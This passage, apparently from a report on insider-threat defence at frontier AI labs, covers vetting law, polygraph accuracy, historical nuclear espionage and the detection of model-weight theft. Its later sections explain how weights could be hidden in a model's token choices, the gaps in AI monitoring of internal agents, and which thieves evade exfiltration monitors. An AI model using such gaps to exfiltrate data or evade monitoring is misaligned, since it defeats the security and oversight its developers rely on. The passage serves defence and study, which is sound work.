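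Outside such requirements, a lab is much less free to consider where people come from. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to discriminate by race or national origin, and covers foreign citizens working in the United States. It makes an exception for security requirements that the government imposes on a job under a statute or executive order, but not for a company's own fear of espionage. A separate immigration law forbids employers to reject citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it.

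Employers have broken these rules while trying to obey export law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents as part of its export checks. The safer practice is to keep export questions separate from the hiring decision and ask them only for jobs that involve controlled technology.

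California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, also regulates how employers conduct background checks. If an employer pays an outside firm for certain background reports, it must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government could keep such information and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few sensitive jobs.

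Either change would protect sources, but it would also repeat part of what went wrong in 1954, when Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see documents used against him. If an investigator confuses an applicant with someone of the same name, the applicant can't correct the mistake without knowing what it is. If some evidence must stay secret, the lab should at least tell the person what kind of concern it has and let someone independent examine the full file. It should also offer less sensitive work where it can, since doubts about whether someone should be able to copy the weights seldom justify dismissing that person.

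## Deciding whether to use the polygraph

Much of vetting is asking people about themselves, and a spy will lie about whatever matters most. The polygraph, or lie detector, is meant to expose such lies. After 1999 the US Energy Department made thousands of people in its nuclear weapons program subject to polygraph tests, but it stopped testing them routinely in 2006. An American AI lab could not copy the original testing program, because the law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. But the government can test a contractor's staff, and an employer may sometimes test a suspect after a theft, so a lab still needs to know how far to trust a result.

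### What the instrument records

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. According to the National Academies' *Lie Detection and the Polygraph*, practitioners believe that lying causes fear or arousal, which changes these readings. They do not claim that the polygraph measures lying directly.

The National Academies' *Use of Polygraph Screening in the U.S. Department of Energy* describes how the department's examiners worked in the early 2000s. The examiner first went through every question with the person, then put one tube around the person's chest, another around the abdomen, plates on two fingers, and a blood-pressure cuff on the upper arm. Each test lasted four to seven minutes. The whole examination, including the interview and several tests, took about two and a half hours if nothing needed following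 up.

A racing heart means little by itself, because some people are nervous throughout the test. The examiner therefore compares reactions to two kinds of question. Relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?" Comparison questions often concern minor wrongdoing, such as stealing a small object from work. In theory, an honest person worries more about the comparison questions and a spy worries more about the relevant ones. If the reactions to the relevant questions are consistently stronger, the examiner records a "significant response" and asks the person to explain it. The other results are "no significant response" and "no opinion". At the Energy Department, three more examiners checked the charts.

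An obvious weakness of the theory is that an honest physicist whose career depends on the espionage question may also react strongly to it. The interview can also affect the result, because examiners try to convince people that the instrument will detect any lie, sometimes with a rigged demonstration.

### Known events and general screening

Polygraph tests work better when investigators can ask about a specific event. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. Screening involves no such event, so the questions have to be general, and a person may not know the truthful answer to "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" Someone who once told a spouse too much may feel like a liar when answering no. AI researchers would have the same difficulty with a question about confidential methods, since many talk about their work at conferences and with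 friends at other companies.

If investigators know a detail that only the culprit would know, they can use a concealed-information test. After OpenAI's staff found the recorder in the conference room, for example, an examiner could have named several hiding places, including the real one, and watched for a stronger reaction to it. One strong reaction could happen by chance, so the examiner would need several such sets of questions. The method would work only while the details remained secret. The test is no use for screening, where nobody knows whether there is anything to conceal.

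### How the Energy Department expanded testing and cut it back

In a classified order in February 1998, President Clinton told the Energy Department to improve its defenses against spying and to consider polygraph tests. The first program affected about 800 people, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). In August 1999, five months after Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, the department proposed to test contractors' employees as well, a group that included most of the laboratories' scientists. They would take a test before receiving access to certain secrets and another every five years.

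Congress made polygraph tests compulsory for the riskiest programs that October and added more people a year later. The Congressional Research Service says the first law covered 13,000 people and the second raised the total to about 20,000. The National Academies put the first figure at only about 1,300, so one of the two sources may have added or dropped a zero by mistake.

Many scientists objected. In 2002 a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, reported "severe morale problems" at the laboratories and advised testing only people with access to the most sensitive secrets. By then the department had asked the National Academies to review the science, and Congress had ordered a new program that would take the review into account.

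The review appeared in October 2002 and advised the government not to rely on polygraph screening. Six months later the department proposed to keep its program anyway, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. Most comments on the proposal were critical, and managers at the weapons laboratories warned about morale and recruitment. A revised plan in 2005 would still have required tests for anyone with regular access to top-secret information. Only one of the ten people and groups who commented on that plan supported its reliance on the polygraph.

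In its final rule, *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), the Department of Energy gave way on the main point and stopped using the polygraph to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause. It kept the tests for narrower purposes, partly because it thought Congress had left it no power to abolish them. It also kept an existing ban on punishing people or denying them access solely because of a test result.

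The 2006 rule was still in force in August 2026, according to the text in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. Counterintelligence staff evaluate people in the most sensitive jobs at least every five years, mainly from their files. The department may require a polygraph test in these cases:

- The evaluation finds signs of hidden or unreported foreign relationships.
- Another agency requires a test before the person can work with it.
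- The person comes up in a random selection.
- A specific incident suggests a foreign threat.

The random selection can include system administrators on classified networks, who are similar to engineers with broad access at an AI lab. Anyone who refuses a test about a specific incident normally loses access to the protected information.

The polygraph program does not seem to have changed substantially in 2025 or 2026. In December 2025 Congress moved the law behind it, *Department of Energy counterintelligence polygraph program*, to another part of the U.S. Code. A clause from 2018 allows the rules to cover American employees with a second nationality during a counterintelligence investigation. An AI lab should not copy this clause, because a second nationality is not evidence that someone was involved in a leak. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* proposed expiry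 dates for many of the department's regulations, but the polygraph rule is not among them.

### What the 2003 review found

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), the National Academies' committee found only 57 studies good enough to use for measuring accuracy. Fifty were laboratory studies, in which students, military trainees and other volunteers typically committed a mock crime and then lied about it. The other seven used the files of police forces or private examiners. All 57 concerned specific incidents, although four added some general questions to imitate screening.

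The committee measured accuracy with an index that runs from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, for a perfect test. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar produces a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen honest person. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory studies and 0.89 in the field studies, so the polygraph is much better than guessing when the examiner knows what to ask about. The share of results that are right also depends on how suspicious a chart must be to count as a failure and on how many of the people tested are lying, so an index of 0.86 does not mean that 86 percent of results are right.

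In studies where the polygraph failed about 10 percent of honest people, it caught 43 percent of the liars in some and all of them in others. The National Research Council thought even the average result probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose by failing. In studies of real cases, researchers often learn the truth from a confession, and people who fail a test are more likely to face the questioning that leads to one. If a liar passes and never confesses, the error may not appear in any study.

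Evidence on screening was much weaker. One study of the test used by the Energy Department gave an index of 0.90, but its design inflated the result. When an honest participant failed, the examiner looked for an innocent explanation and could then drop the person from the study, but nobody looked for reasons to drop the liars. The only results from real screening came from 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, who answered questions about convictions, bankruptcies and marijuana. Their tests gave an index of 0.81, but that study fell below the committee's minimum standard.

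In some of the screening experiments, examiners could also tell that a person had lied but not which answer was the lie. An examiner who suspects that a spy has lied might therefore ask about the wrong subject, hear about some trivial lapse and accept it as the explanation.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To illustrate the problem, the committee imagined an organization of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered higher than a real screening test could achieve. The organization can set a strict threshold, which fails anyone whose chart looks slightly suspicious, or a lenient one, which fails only those with the most suspicious charts. The last two rows of the table below follow from the committee's figures.

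| Result | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Honest people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Honest people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

With the strict threshold, someone who fails has only about a one in 200 chance of being a spy, and investigators have to look into all 1,606 people who fail. With the lenient threshold, 41 people fail and two are spies, so the chance rises to about one in twenty. But the other eight spies keep their jobs and have a passed test on their records.

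Passing the lenient test is only weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. It lowers the chance that a randomly chosen employee is one from 0.10 percent to 0.08 percent. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing clears a person of suspicion. A manager who believes this might relax other precautions, which could leave the organization less safe than if it had never tested anyone.

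Doctors also use imperfect tests for screening, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients whose first result is positive. Nobody has such a second test for spies, so each failed polygraph calls for a full investigation.

The polygraph is more useful when there is already good reason to suspect someone. The committee considered a test with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch half of all liars. If other evidence gives a suspect a 50 percent chance of being guilty, failing the test raises it to 81 percent. If the person tested is one of 1,000 employees, only one of whom is a spy, failing raises the chance to only about 0.4 percent.

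An AI lab investigating a leak would often fall between these cases. Suppose that 20 people knew a stolen method and one of them leaked it. The committee's figures imply that this test fails about 11.5 percent of honest people, or about two of the 19 here. The chance that a person who fails is the leaker is then about 19 percent:

0.5 / (0.5 + 19 × 0.115) = 19%

The polygraph would help investigators decide where to look first, but four out of five people who failed would be innocent, and the leaker would have an even chance of passing.

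### Deterrence and admissions

Supporters of screening can accept this arithmetic and still defend the test. If people believe a polygraph will expose them, some will decide not to spy, some will not apply for the job and others will confess during the examination. The committee thought testing probably had some value of this kind, but that value depends on people believing the test works, whether or not it does.

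Some evidence about admissions comes from the Defense Department, which reported that 290 people showed significant responses or gave substantive information in 8,784 counterintelligence tests, about 3 percent. This figure combines confessions with suspicious charts, and serious offenses with small ones. It also doesn't show how many people would have made the same admissions in an ordinary interview. Screening does sometimes help catch a spy. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia, did badly in routine tests in 1995, and investigators arrested him the following year.

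There is less evidence on deterrence, and the committee was struck by how little research there was. It thought random tests probably deter people more than tests at fixed intervals, and the Energy Department used this argument to justify selecting people at random. Deterrence also conflicts with fairness to honest staff, because people may stop fearing a test that almost nobody fails, but if many people fail, most of them will be innocent.

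An AI lab would probably get less deterrence from the polygraph than most employers do, because its researchers understand base rates and can read the committee's table for themselves. The weapons scientists could too, and their opposition helped end routine screening.

### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, passed one in 1994. These cases prove that a serious spy can pass, but we can't use them to estimate how often spies do, because the test records of known spies are largely classified and nobody can count the spies who passed and were never caught.

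The committee thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have escaped detection until he had done considerable damage, even if he had taken three polygraph tests like the FBI's during 15 years of spying. With the lenient threshold in the table, a spy has an 80 percent chance of passing each test. If the results were independent, he would have a 51 percent chance of passing all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and a less accurate test would give him a better chance.

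People can also deliberately alter the bodily signals that a polygraph measures. The committee found that some deceptive people had avoided detection this way under laboratory conditions, and it was most worried about spies with strong motives and resources. The polygraph may therefore work worst against state-trained agents, the people an AI lab would most want to catch.

### Research since 2003

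*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2018) reviewed the studies published after the National Academies' report and found that the quality of the research had hardly improved and that the report's main conclusions still stood.

The polygraph industry is more optimistic. The website *Does the Polygraph Work*, which has an interest in the answer, cites a 2021 analysis of many studies that gave an accuracy index of 0.91, and it argues that the test performs well in real investigations. A lab can decide about screening without settling the dispute, because the committee's table already assumes an index of 0.90. At that accuracy, a test with a strict threshold still fails about 200 honest people for each spy it catches.

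Tests about a known event still look better. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026) reports an experiment in which a concealed-information test correctly classified 30 of 34 people, or 88 percent. The researchers excluded five other examinations after an examiner saw signs that participants were trying to distort the results. If those five count as inconclusive, the test correctly classified 30 of 39 people, or 77 percent.

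Some officials hope AI will do better. The Pentagon wants $30.3 million for an AI lie detector to vet its staff, according to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) quotes critics who object that scanning voices and faces for lies has no scientific backing and will compound errors. If an honest person's fear produces the same signals as a spy's lie, software can't tell the two apart by scoring those signals, even though it can score charts more consistently than tired or biased examiners.

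Any new detector would also need to be far more accurate than the polygraph to be useful for screening. In the committee's example, the polygraph fails 1,598 honest people. A test that catches eight of the ten spies would have to fail no more than eight honest people for spies to make up half of those who fail.

Schneid (2026) reported in *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* that the Pentagon was also testing its own people in 2026 to find the source of a leak. A leak is at least a known event, so examiners can ask specific questions about it. But as investigators test more people, the chance that any one of them is the leaker falls, and the hunt becomes more like screening. O'Neill (2026), who had spent 27 years at the CIA, warned in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that such tests can give a false appearance of certainty.

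### What the law allows a lab to do

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from using lie detectors on applicants or employees. They may not ask for a test or punish anyone for refusing one, as Boston University's *Polygraph Protection Act* explains, so a lab can't avoid the ban by calling its tests voluntary. The act's definition of a lie detector includes voice-stress analyzers and similar devices, so it probably covers AI systems that judge honesty from a voice or face. California also bars private employers from requiring a polygraph test as a condition of employment.

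One exemption could apply after a theft. It lets a company ask an employee to take a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, including one from industrial espionage, if the employee had access to what was taken and the company has a reasonable suspicion that he or she was involved. The company must explain the suspicion in writing. Without other evidence, it may not dismiss the employee because of the result or for refusing the test. Access alone is not normally enough for reasonable suspicion, so a lab could not test all 20 people who knew a stolen method just because they knew it.

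The act does not apply to government employers. It also lets the federal government test the staff of some contractors, including those working for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies and those with access to top-secret information. If an AI lab takes on such work, some of its engineers might have to pass a government test to stay on the project. The lab should ask about this before signing the contract and tell the engineers before they join.

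Polygraph laws differ between countries. *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* describes banks that test applicants, and regularly retest employees in sensitive roles, about bribery, insider trading and disclosure of confidential information. A lab with foreign offices might therefore be free to screen staff there. But the same arithmetic would apply, and testing only those employees would show them that the lab trusted them less.

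### What testing would cost an AI lab

Public proposals to give AI researchers polygraph tests are rare. AI Frontiers suggested that some applicants to a government AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project might have to take a polygraph. It did not argue that the test would catch spies, and the program it described would keep monitoring people who had passed.

If such a program tested 1,000 researchers with the strict threshold, about 160 honest people would fail. Investigators would have to clear each of them, and managers would have to decide whether to let them keep working in the meantime. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years. A researcher kept away from frontier models for even six months would fall behind, and a competitor would probably offer them a job well before then. The Energy Department's managers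 worried about losing weapons scientists, even though those scientists have fewer places to go.

The burden might also fall unevenly. The committee found evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatized group or know that others suspect them. Research on race was sparse and inconsistent. In one set of training examinations, truthful African Americans failed significantly more often than truthful white people, but another study of 375 tests found no reliable difference in accuracy. Nobody has tested whether Chinese-born AI researchers would fail more often than their colleagues, but a lab should not rule this out, because many scientists of Chinese descent already feel under suspicion.

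The case against routine screening at the weapons laboratories applies at least as strongly to an AI lab. Spies are probably rare there too, the questions would be just as vague, and the staff could leave more easily. If a government contract requires tests, the lab should try to limit them to the few people who need the most sensitive access. It should also ask for the same ban the Energy Department has on decisions based solely on a test result, and for a deadline by which investigators must clear a person or produce other evidence.

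A lab can try to get some of the admissions without a polygraph. Its security staff could regularly ask people in sensitive jobs about outside offers, requests for information and mistakes in handling files, and promise not to punish them for minor lapses they report. Such interviews might produce fewer confessions than a polygraph examination, and a determined spy would lie in them. But an honest employee could admit having said too much at a conference without becoming a suspect, and the lab would learn which secrets had probably got out.

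## Detecting theft in time

No interview or test will find every spy in advance, so a lab also has to detect theft. In most of the nuclear cases, the detection lag, the time between the first theft and the owner's discovery of it, was years long. Late discovery was still useful because a stolen bomb design took years to use, but a thief with enough chips can use a stolen model the same day.

### How long the nuclear spies went unnoticed

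The owner of a secret may learn of a theft decades before the public does, so the table gives a separate date for each. Several dates are approximate.

| Person | First theft | Identified by the authorities | Exposed in public | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941 or 1942 | Summer 1949 | Early 1950 | 7 to 8 years |
| Ted Hall | Late 1944 | About 1950 | 1995 | 5 to 6 years |
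| David Greenglass | Around the start of 1945 | 1950 | 1950 | About 5 years |
| George Koval | 1944 or 1945 | Mid-1950s | 2007 | About 10 years |
| A. Q. Khan | By late 1974 | Suspected in 1975; official inquiry in 1979 | 1979 | 1 to 5 years |

The public learned of Hall's spying about 50 years after it happened, although the American government had known about him for most of that time. Koval became widely known only when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award in 2007, long after the FBI had investigated him.

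Khan aroused suspicion earliest, but this did little good. His employer moved him to other work, and the Dutch government took about four more years to establish how much he could have learned. An owner can't tell from someone's odd behavior alone which secrets have been taken.

Keeping secrets on computers does not by itself make theft quicker to detect. Investigators took about five years to find the weapons code that Wen Ho Lee had copied, although some of it was on the laboratory's unclassified network.

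### How Venona identified the spies

Nobody caught Fuchs or Hall in the act. The evidence against them came from Venona, a secret American program to decrypt Soviet telegrams. According to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story*, the US Army began the work in February 1943, using copies of telegrams it had been collecting since 1939.

A Soviet code clerk first replaced each word or phrase with a number from a codebook. The clerk then added random numbers from a one-time pad, a set of pages that only the sender and the receiver have and that they should use only once. Nobody can break a message enciphered correctly in this way. But the Soviet Union's own manufacturing center had apparently reused some of the pages. If two coded messages, A and B, have the same random numbers R added to them, a codebreaker can subtract one from the other and R disappears:

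(A + R) − (B + R) = A − B

The result is still in code, but it has patterns an analyst can study. Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found the weakness in trade messages in 1943. Meredith Gardner, a language teacher, began to read parts of Soviet intelligence messages in 1946. That December he found the names of leading Manhattan Project scientists in a two-year-old telegram.

The codebreakers read none of the messages in real time and never managed to read most of them. They eventually read 49 percent of the telegrams that Soviet intelligence officers in New York sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 15 percent of those from 1943 and under 2 percent of those from 1942.

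Even a readable telegram usually referred to spies by cover names. OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a history from the US Energy Department, explains that the FBI matched most of these names to real people through details of their work, lives and appearance. Julius Rosenberg was easy to identify because one message gave his wife's name as Ethel. Hall's cover name, "Mlad", means "youngster", and his real name also appeared in a message. Fuchs's cover names were "Charles" and "Rest". The FBI was looking for a foreign-born scientist, and it found that a sister of Fuchs had briefly attended Swarthmore College, according to Spartacus Educational's *Venona Project*. It identified him in the summer of 1949. Several other people in the atomic telegrams, including one called "Pers", remain unidentified.

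The Soviet Union learned about the program early. Bill Weisband, a Soviet agent, worked in the codebreakers' Russian section from 1945, and Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence, regularly received summaries of the translations from 1949. But neither could do anything about the old telegrams, because the Americans already had copies.

Venona depended on an adversary's mistake, which an AI lab can't count on. But a lab can copy the habit of keeping records before anyone knows how they will be used. If it deletes its access logs after 90 days, it may be unable to trace a theft discovered a year later. It should also store the logs where the people whose actions they record can't alter them, so that an insider who hears about an investigation can't erase the evidence.

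### Why Hall was never prosecuted

Venona gave investigators names, but they were unwilling to use it as evidence in court. When British investigators first questioned Fuchs, he denied spying, and they had too little other evidence to charge him. James Skardon of MI5 kept interviewing Fuchs and let him believe he could keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs confessed in January 1950.

After confessing, Fuchs identified his courier, Harry Gold, who led investigators to Greenglass. Greenglass then implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, as ClearanceJobs' *The Power of Counterintelligence* (2022) recounts.

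Hall did not confess when the FBI questioned him. The government had no other evidence strong enough to convict him, and it thought Venona too valuable to reveal in open court, so it let him go.

A lab could have the same difficulty if it discovers a thief through a secret monitoring method, because describing the method at trial would help the next thief avoid it. It therefore also needs ordinary evidence that it can show in court without revealing its secret methods, such as access logs, door records and camera footage. The lab can also withdraw someone's access without a conviction, though it should let the person answer the evidence first if the delay is safe.

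### What late detection was still worth

When an owner discovers a theft, the time left before the thief can use the secret is roughly:

time left = time the thief needs − detection lag

Fuchs handed over the plutonium bomb's design in June 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its copy about 50 months later. The FBI identified him at about the time of the test. If it had identified him in 1946, the United States and Britain would have had about three years to tighten their control of uranium and equipment, or to prepare for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union could not have built the bomb much sooner in response, because it still had to mine the uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium.

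Khan's case left more time to respond because Pakistan had to buy thousands of steel tubes and many inverters from European companies before it could enrich uranium. A full warning in 1975 would have given governments several years to stop some of these sales.

Identifying Fuchs late still had benefits. It ended his work at Harwell, where he could have resumed spying. It led investigators to Rosenberg's group, whose targets included jet aircraft, radar and rockets as well as the bomb. It also gave the British and American governments a better idea of what the Soviet Union knew. An AI lab that discovers an old theft can look for accomplices, close the route the thief used and protect its next model.

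### Why stolen weights leave less time

If someone steals plutonium, an inventory should show that some is missing. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so the lab's model keeps answering customers and nothing seems wrong. Copying nuclear documents also leaves the originals in place, but using what they describe takes years of building, and using stolen weights does not. Unless the lab notices the theft while the file is still being transferred, it will probably be too late to stop the thief from using the weights.

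Nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy of the weights, either. A court can order a company to delete it but cannot be certain that no other copy exists, and a foreign government can ignore the order. The lab also cannot disable stolen weights the way it can disable a stolen password by replacing it.

A lab may have more time to respond to the theft of algorithmic secrets, because a rival that steals a training method has to train a model with it, which can take weeks or months. But the lab is less likely to notice the loss of a method than the copying of a huge file, and it has few ways to interrupt a training run in another country.

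### What an egress limit buys

The size of the weight file gives a lab its best chance of noticing in time. A model with a trillion parameters, or learned numbers, takes up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 million bytes per second, so it can send the file in:

10¹² / (125 × 10⁶) = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

If an egress limit holds outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model file takes about 11.6 days to send out. The limit delays the thief less if they take a smaller version of the model, such as one that stores each number in 4 bits.

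| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 23 days |
| Weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days |
| 4-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 5.8 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 1.4 days |
| 50 pages of plain text | 150 kilobytes | About a thousandth of a second | 0.15 seconds |

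The extra days help only if somebody is watching. Suppose that each day of sending gives the lab a 20 percent chance of noticing. The chance that it notices before the one-terabyte file has left is:

1 − 0.8^(days needed)

The limit raises the chance of detecting the theft in time from about 2 percent to about 92 percent. But if the lab's monitoring has only a 2 percent chance of detecting the theft each day, the total chance with the limit is only 21 percent.

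The limit also has to cover the whole network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server could send one megabyte per second, the attacker could copy out the one-terabyte file in 100 seconds.

A limit this strict would suit a network for storing or training models, but not one that answers customers. Servers that send out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day need an average of 11.6 megabytes per second, and a thief could try to hide the weights in that traffic. A network limit also doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a storage drive, so a lab has to control the ports on its machines and who can enter the rooms that hold them.

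An egress limit does almost nothing to protect secrets short enough to remember. Fifty pages of text pass through it in a fraction of a second, and a researcher who repeats a method over dinner sends nothing through the network. To detect that kind of loss, a lab has to rely on colleagues who report strange questions, on interviews with departing staff and, sometimes, on what a competitor does next.

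### What labs disclose about their monitoring

Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the company's egress limits, which restrict how much data can leave its systems, as preliminary and somewhat experimental. Setting them had forced the company to learn how data was leaving, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic hoped eventually to make the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the network would have great difficulty removing the weights before someone noticed. It thought it might one day have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

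Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says that security systems can block traffic when an unusual amount of data starts to leave. The company also collects security logs in one place, where software scans them for suspicious activity, and sets up honeypots, which are decoys such as a file with a tempting name that nobody needs for work. Honest employees have little reason to open such a file, so anyone who does deserves a closer look, though they may just be curious.

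In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. But, as in 2025, it did not claim to protect against sophisticated insiders, state programs that target the company, or about ten other groups with the resources of a state. It admitted that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security.

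Those two exclusions still stood in August, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the company thought no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. It listed ten security measures, including the egress limits, but blacked out caveats on six without saying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have a serious weakness.

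According to the same commentary, Anthropic used AI models to monitor its internal AI agents, fully covering some common kinds of agent but checking only 0.2 percent of certain other traffic. If a theft involved ten suspicious requests in that traffic, the chance of checking at least one would be about 2 percent (1 − 0.998¹⁰). Besides exposing a guilty employee or agent, a good log can clear an innocent one. In one incident, an agent outside the monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believed that the agent had made a mistake but had no record to confirm it.

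Another incident showed the difference between a fast response and fast detection. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to several models, one of them unreleased. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already had access to the unreleased model for about two weeks. They did not get any weights.

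Anthropic has since widened its monitoring of individual machines and of its internal AI agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). The company also reported that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, that fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems with weights, and that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

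Labs are hiring people to watch for insiders, too. According to Constantin, Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Such a team can combine what different departments know. A manager may know that an engineer is about to resign, while the network team knows that the engineer has downloaded far more than usual. Linwei Ding, for example, downloaded Google's documents shortly before he resigned.

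### Weights hidden in a model's answers

Servers that answer customers have to send data out, so researchers have looked for ways to detect stolen weights in ordinary traffic. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, and several tokens are often equally suitable. Someone who controls the server could use those choices to hide a tiny part of the weights in each answer, which would still look normal.

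A lab can check for this by repeating some requests on a trusted machine. The model uses random numbers to choose tokens, and a second machine using the same numbers should produce nearly the same answer. Differences may be a sign of tampering. In tests on one model, Rinberg and colleagues used this approach to reduce the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent. They estimated that if the servers sent out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If costs fall 13-fold a year, as assumed earlier, the same work would by then cost about a quarter as much. The method slows this kind of theft but does not prevent it, and it does not detect an insider who copies the weights from storage.

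Honest servers also produce slightly different outputs, because small rounding differences can change a close choice between two tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest answers, depending on the model. An alarm that went off at every mismatch would therefore be useless. Even a much better alarm will probably go off falsely if it runs for long enough. If each check independently has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 250 checks is about 92 percent (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰).

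Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add up weak evidence over many answers. The monitor's score starts at 1, rises when suspicious mismatches occur more often than they should on an honest server, and falls when they don't. On an honest server the score has no tendency to grow, so the chance that it will reach 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. They set the alarm at 200 and allow another half a percent for errors in measuring normal traffic, which limits the total chance of a false alarm to 1 percent.

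The monitor detected every simulated attack by a thief who did not know the server's random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms in the tests. Better-informed thieves who sent less data often escaped, and on two of the four models they nearly always did. Such leaks might be too slow to steal a whole model, but they could still carry small secrets. The limit on false alarms holds only if customers' requests and the server's software stay much the same as when the lab measured normal traffic.

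### Recognizing a stolen model afterwards

A lab can compare its own weights with a file that a thief publishes, but if the thief only sells access to the model, the lab has to identify it from its answers. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. The lab could then type the phrase into a suspicious service and check for that response.

A match alone would not prove theft, because the seller might be an ordinary customer who passes questions to the lab's own service and resells the answers. The lab could rule this out by checking whether the phrase had also reached its own servers. Further training might remove the hidden response, so a stolen model might not produce a match. Only a few people should know the phrase, because an insider who knew it could tell the thief what to remove.

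Resemblance in style is much weaker evidence of theft, because a competitor can imitate a model by training its own on that model's answers, without having the weights. The lab may object to that too, but it should not start looking for a spy on this evidence alone.

A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it private. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, because other countries would then know about the theft. The victim would probably also improve its security, which would make the next theft harder. If government analysts or hackers use the model in a closed data center, the lab has no public service it can query to check for the stolen model.

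An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb test within days, but running a stolen model produces no comparable signal. The hackers of the state that stole it might become more capable, but they could also have done so with the state's own models or with models that anyone can download. The lab might learn of the theft from an intelligence agency, a defector or another spy's confession, or it might never learn of it.

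### False alarms and the trust of staff

Monitoring people is harder than monitoring servers, partly because people's habits change. An engineer who joins a new project may suddenly download thousands of files and work at night. A system that treats every change in behavior as suspicious will mostly flag legitimate work.

Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, and its software wrongly flags each of them on one working day in a thousand. That makes three false alarms a day, or about 750 in a year of 250 working days. If there is one real theft that year and the software flags it, investigators still have to find it among the false alarms, and they may start to dismiss alerts without reading them carefully. Something similar happened in a different part of Anthropic's work, where software flagged flawed training tasks but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the tasks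 stayed in use longer than they should have.

The lab could wait for two unrelated warning signs before it opens an investigation. If each occurs by chance on one day in a thousand for a given employee, both will occur together on about one day in a million, which is less than one false alarm a year for the whole company. The real number will be higher because warning signs are rarely unrelated. A new project, for example, can lead to both more downloads and late nights. Some thieves will also produce only one sign. An attempt to copy the full weights should therefore trigger an immediate response on its own, while a slightly unusual number of downloaded documents can wait for more evidence.

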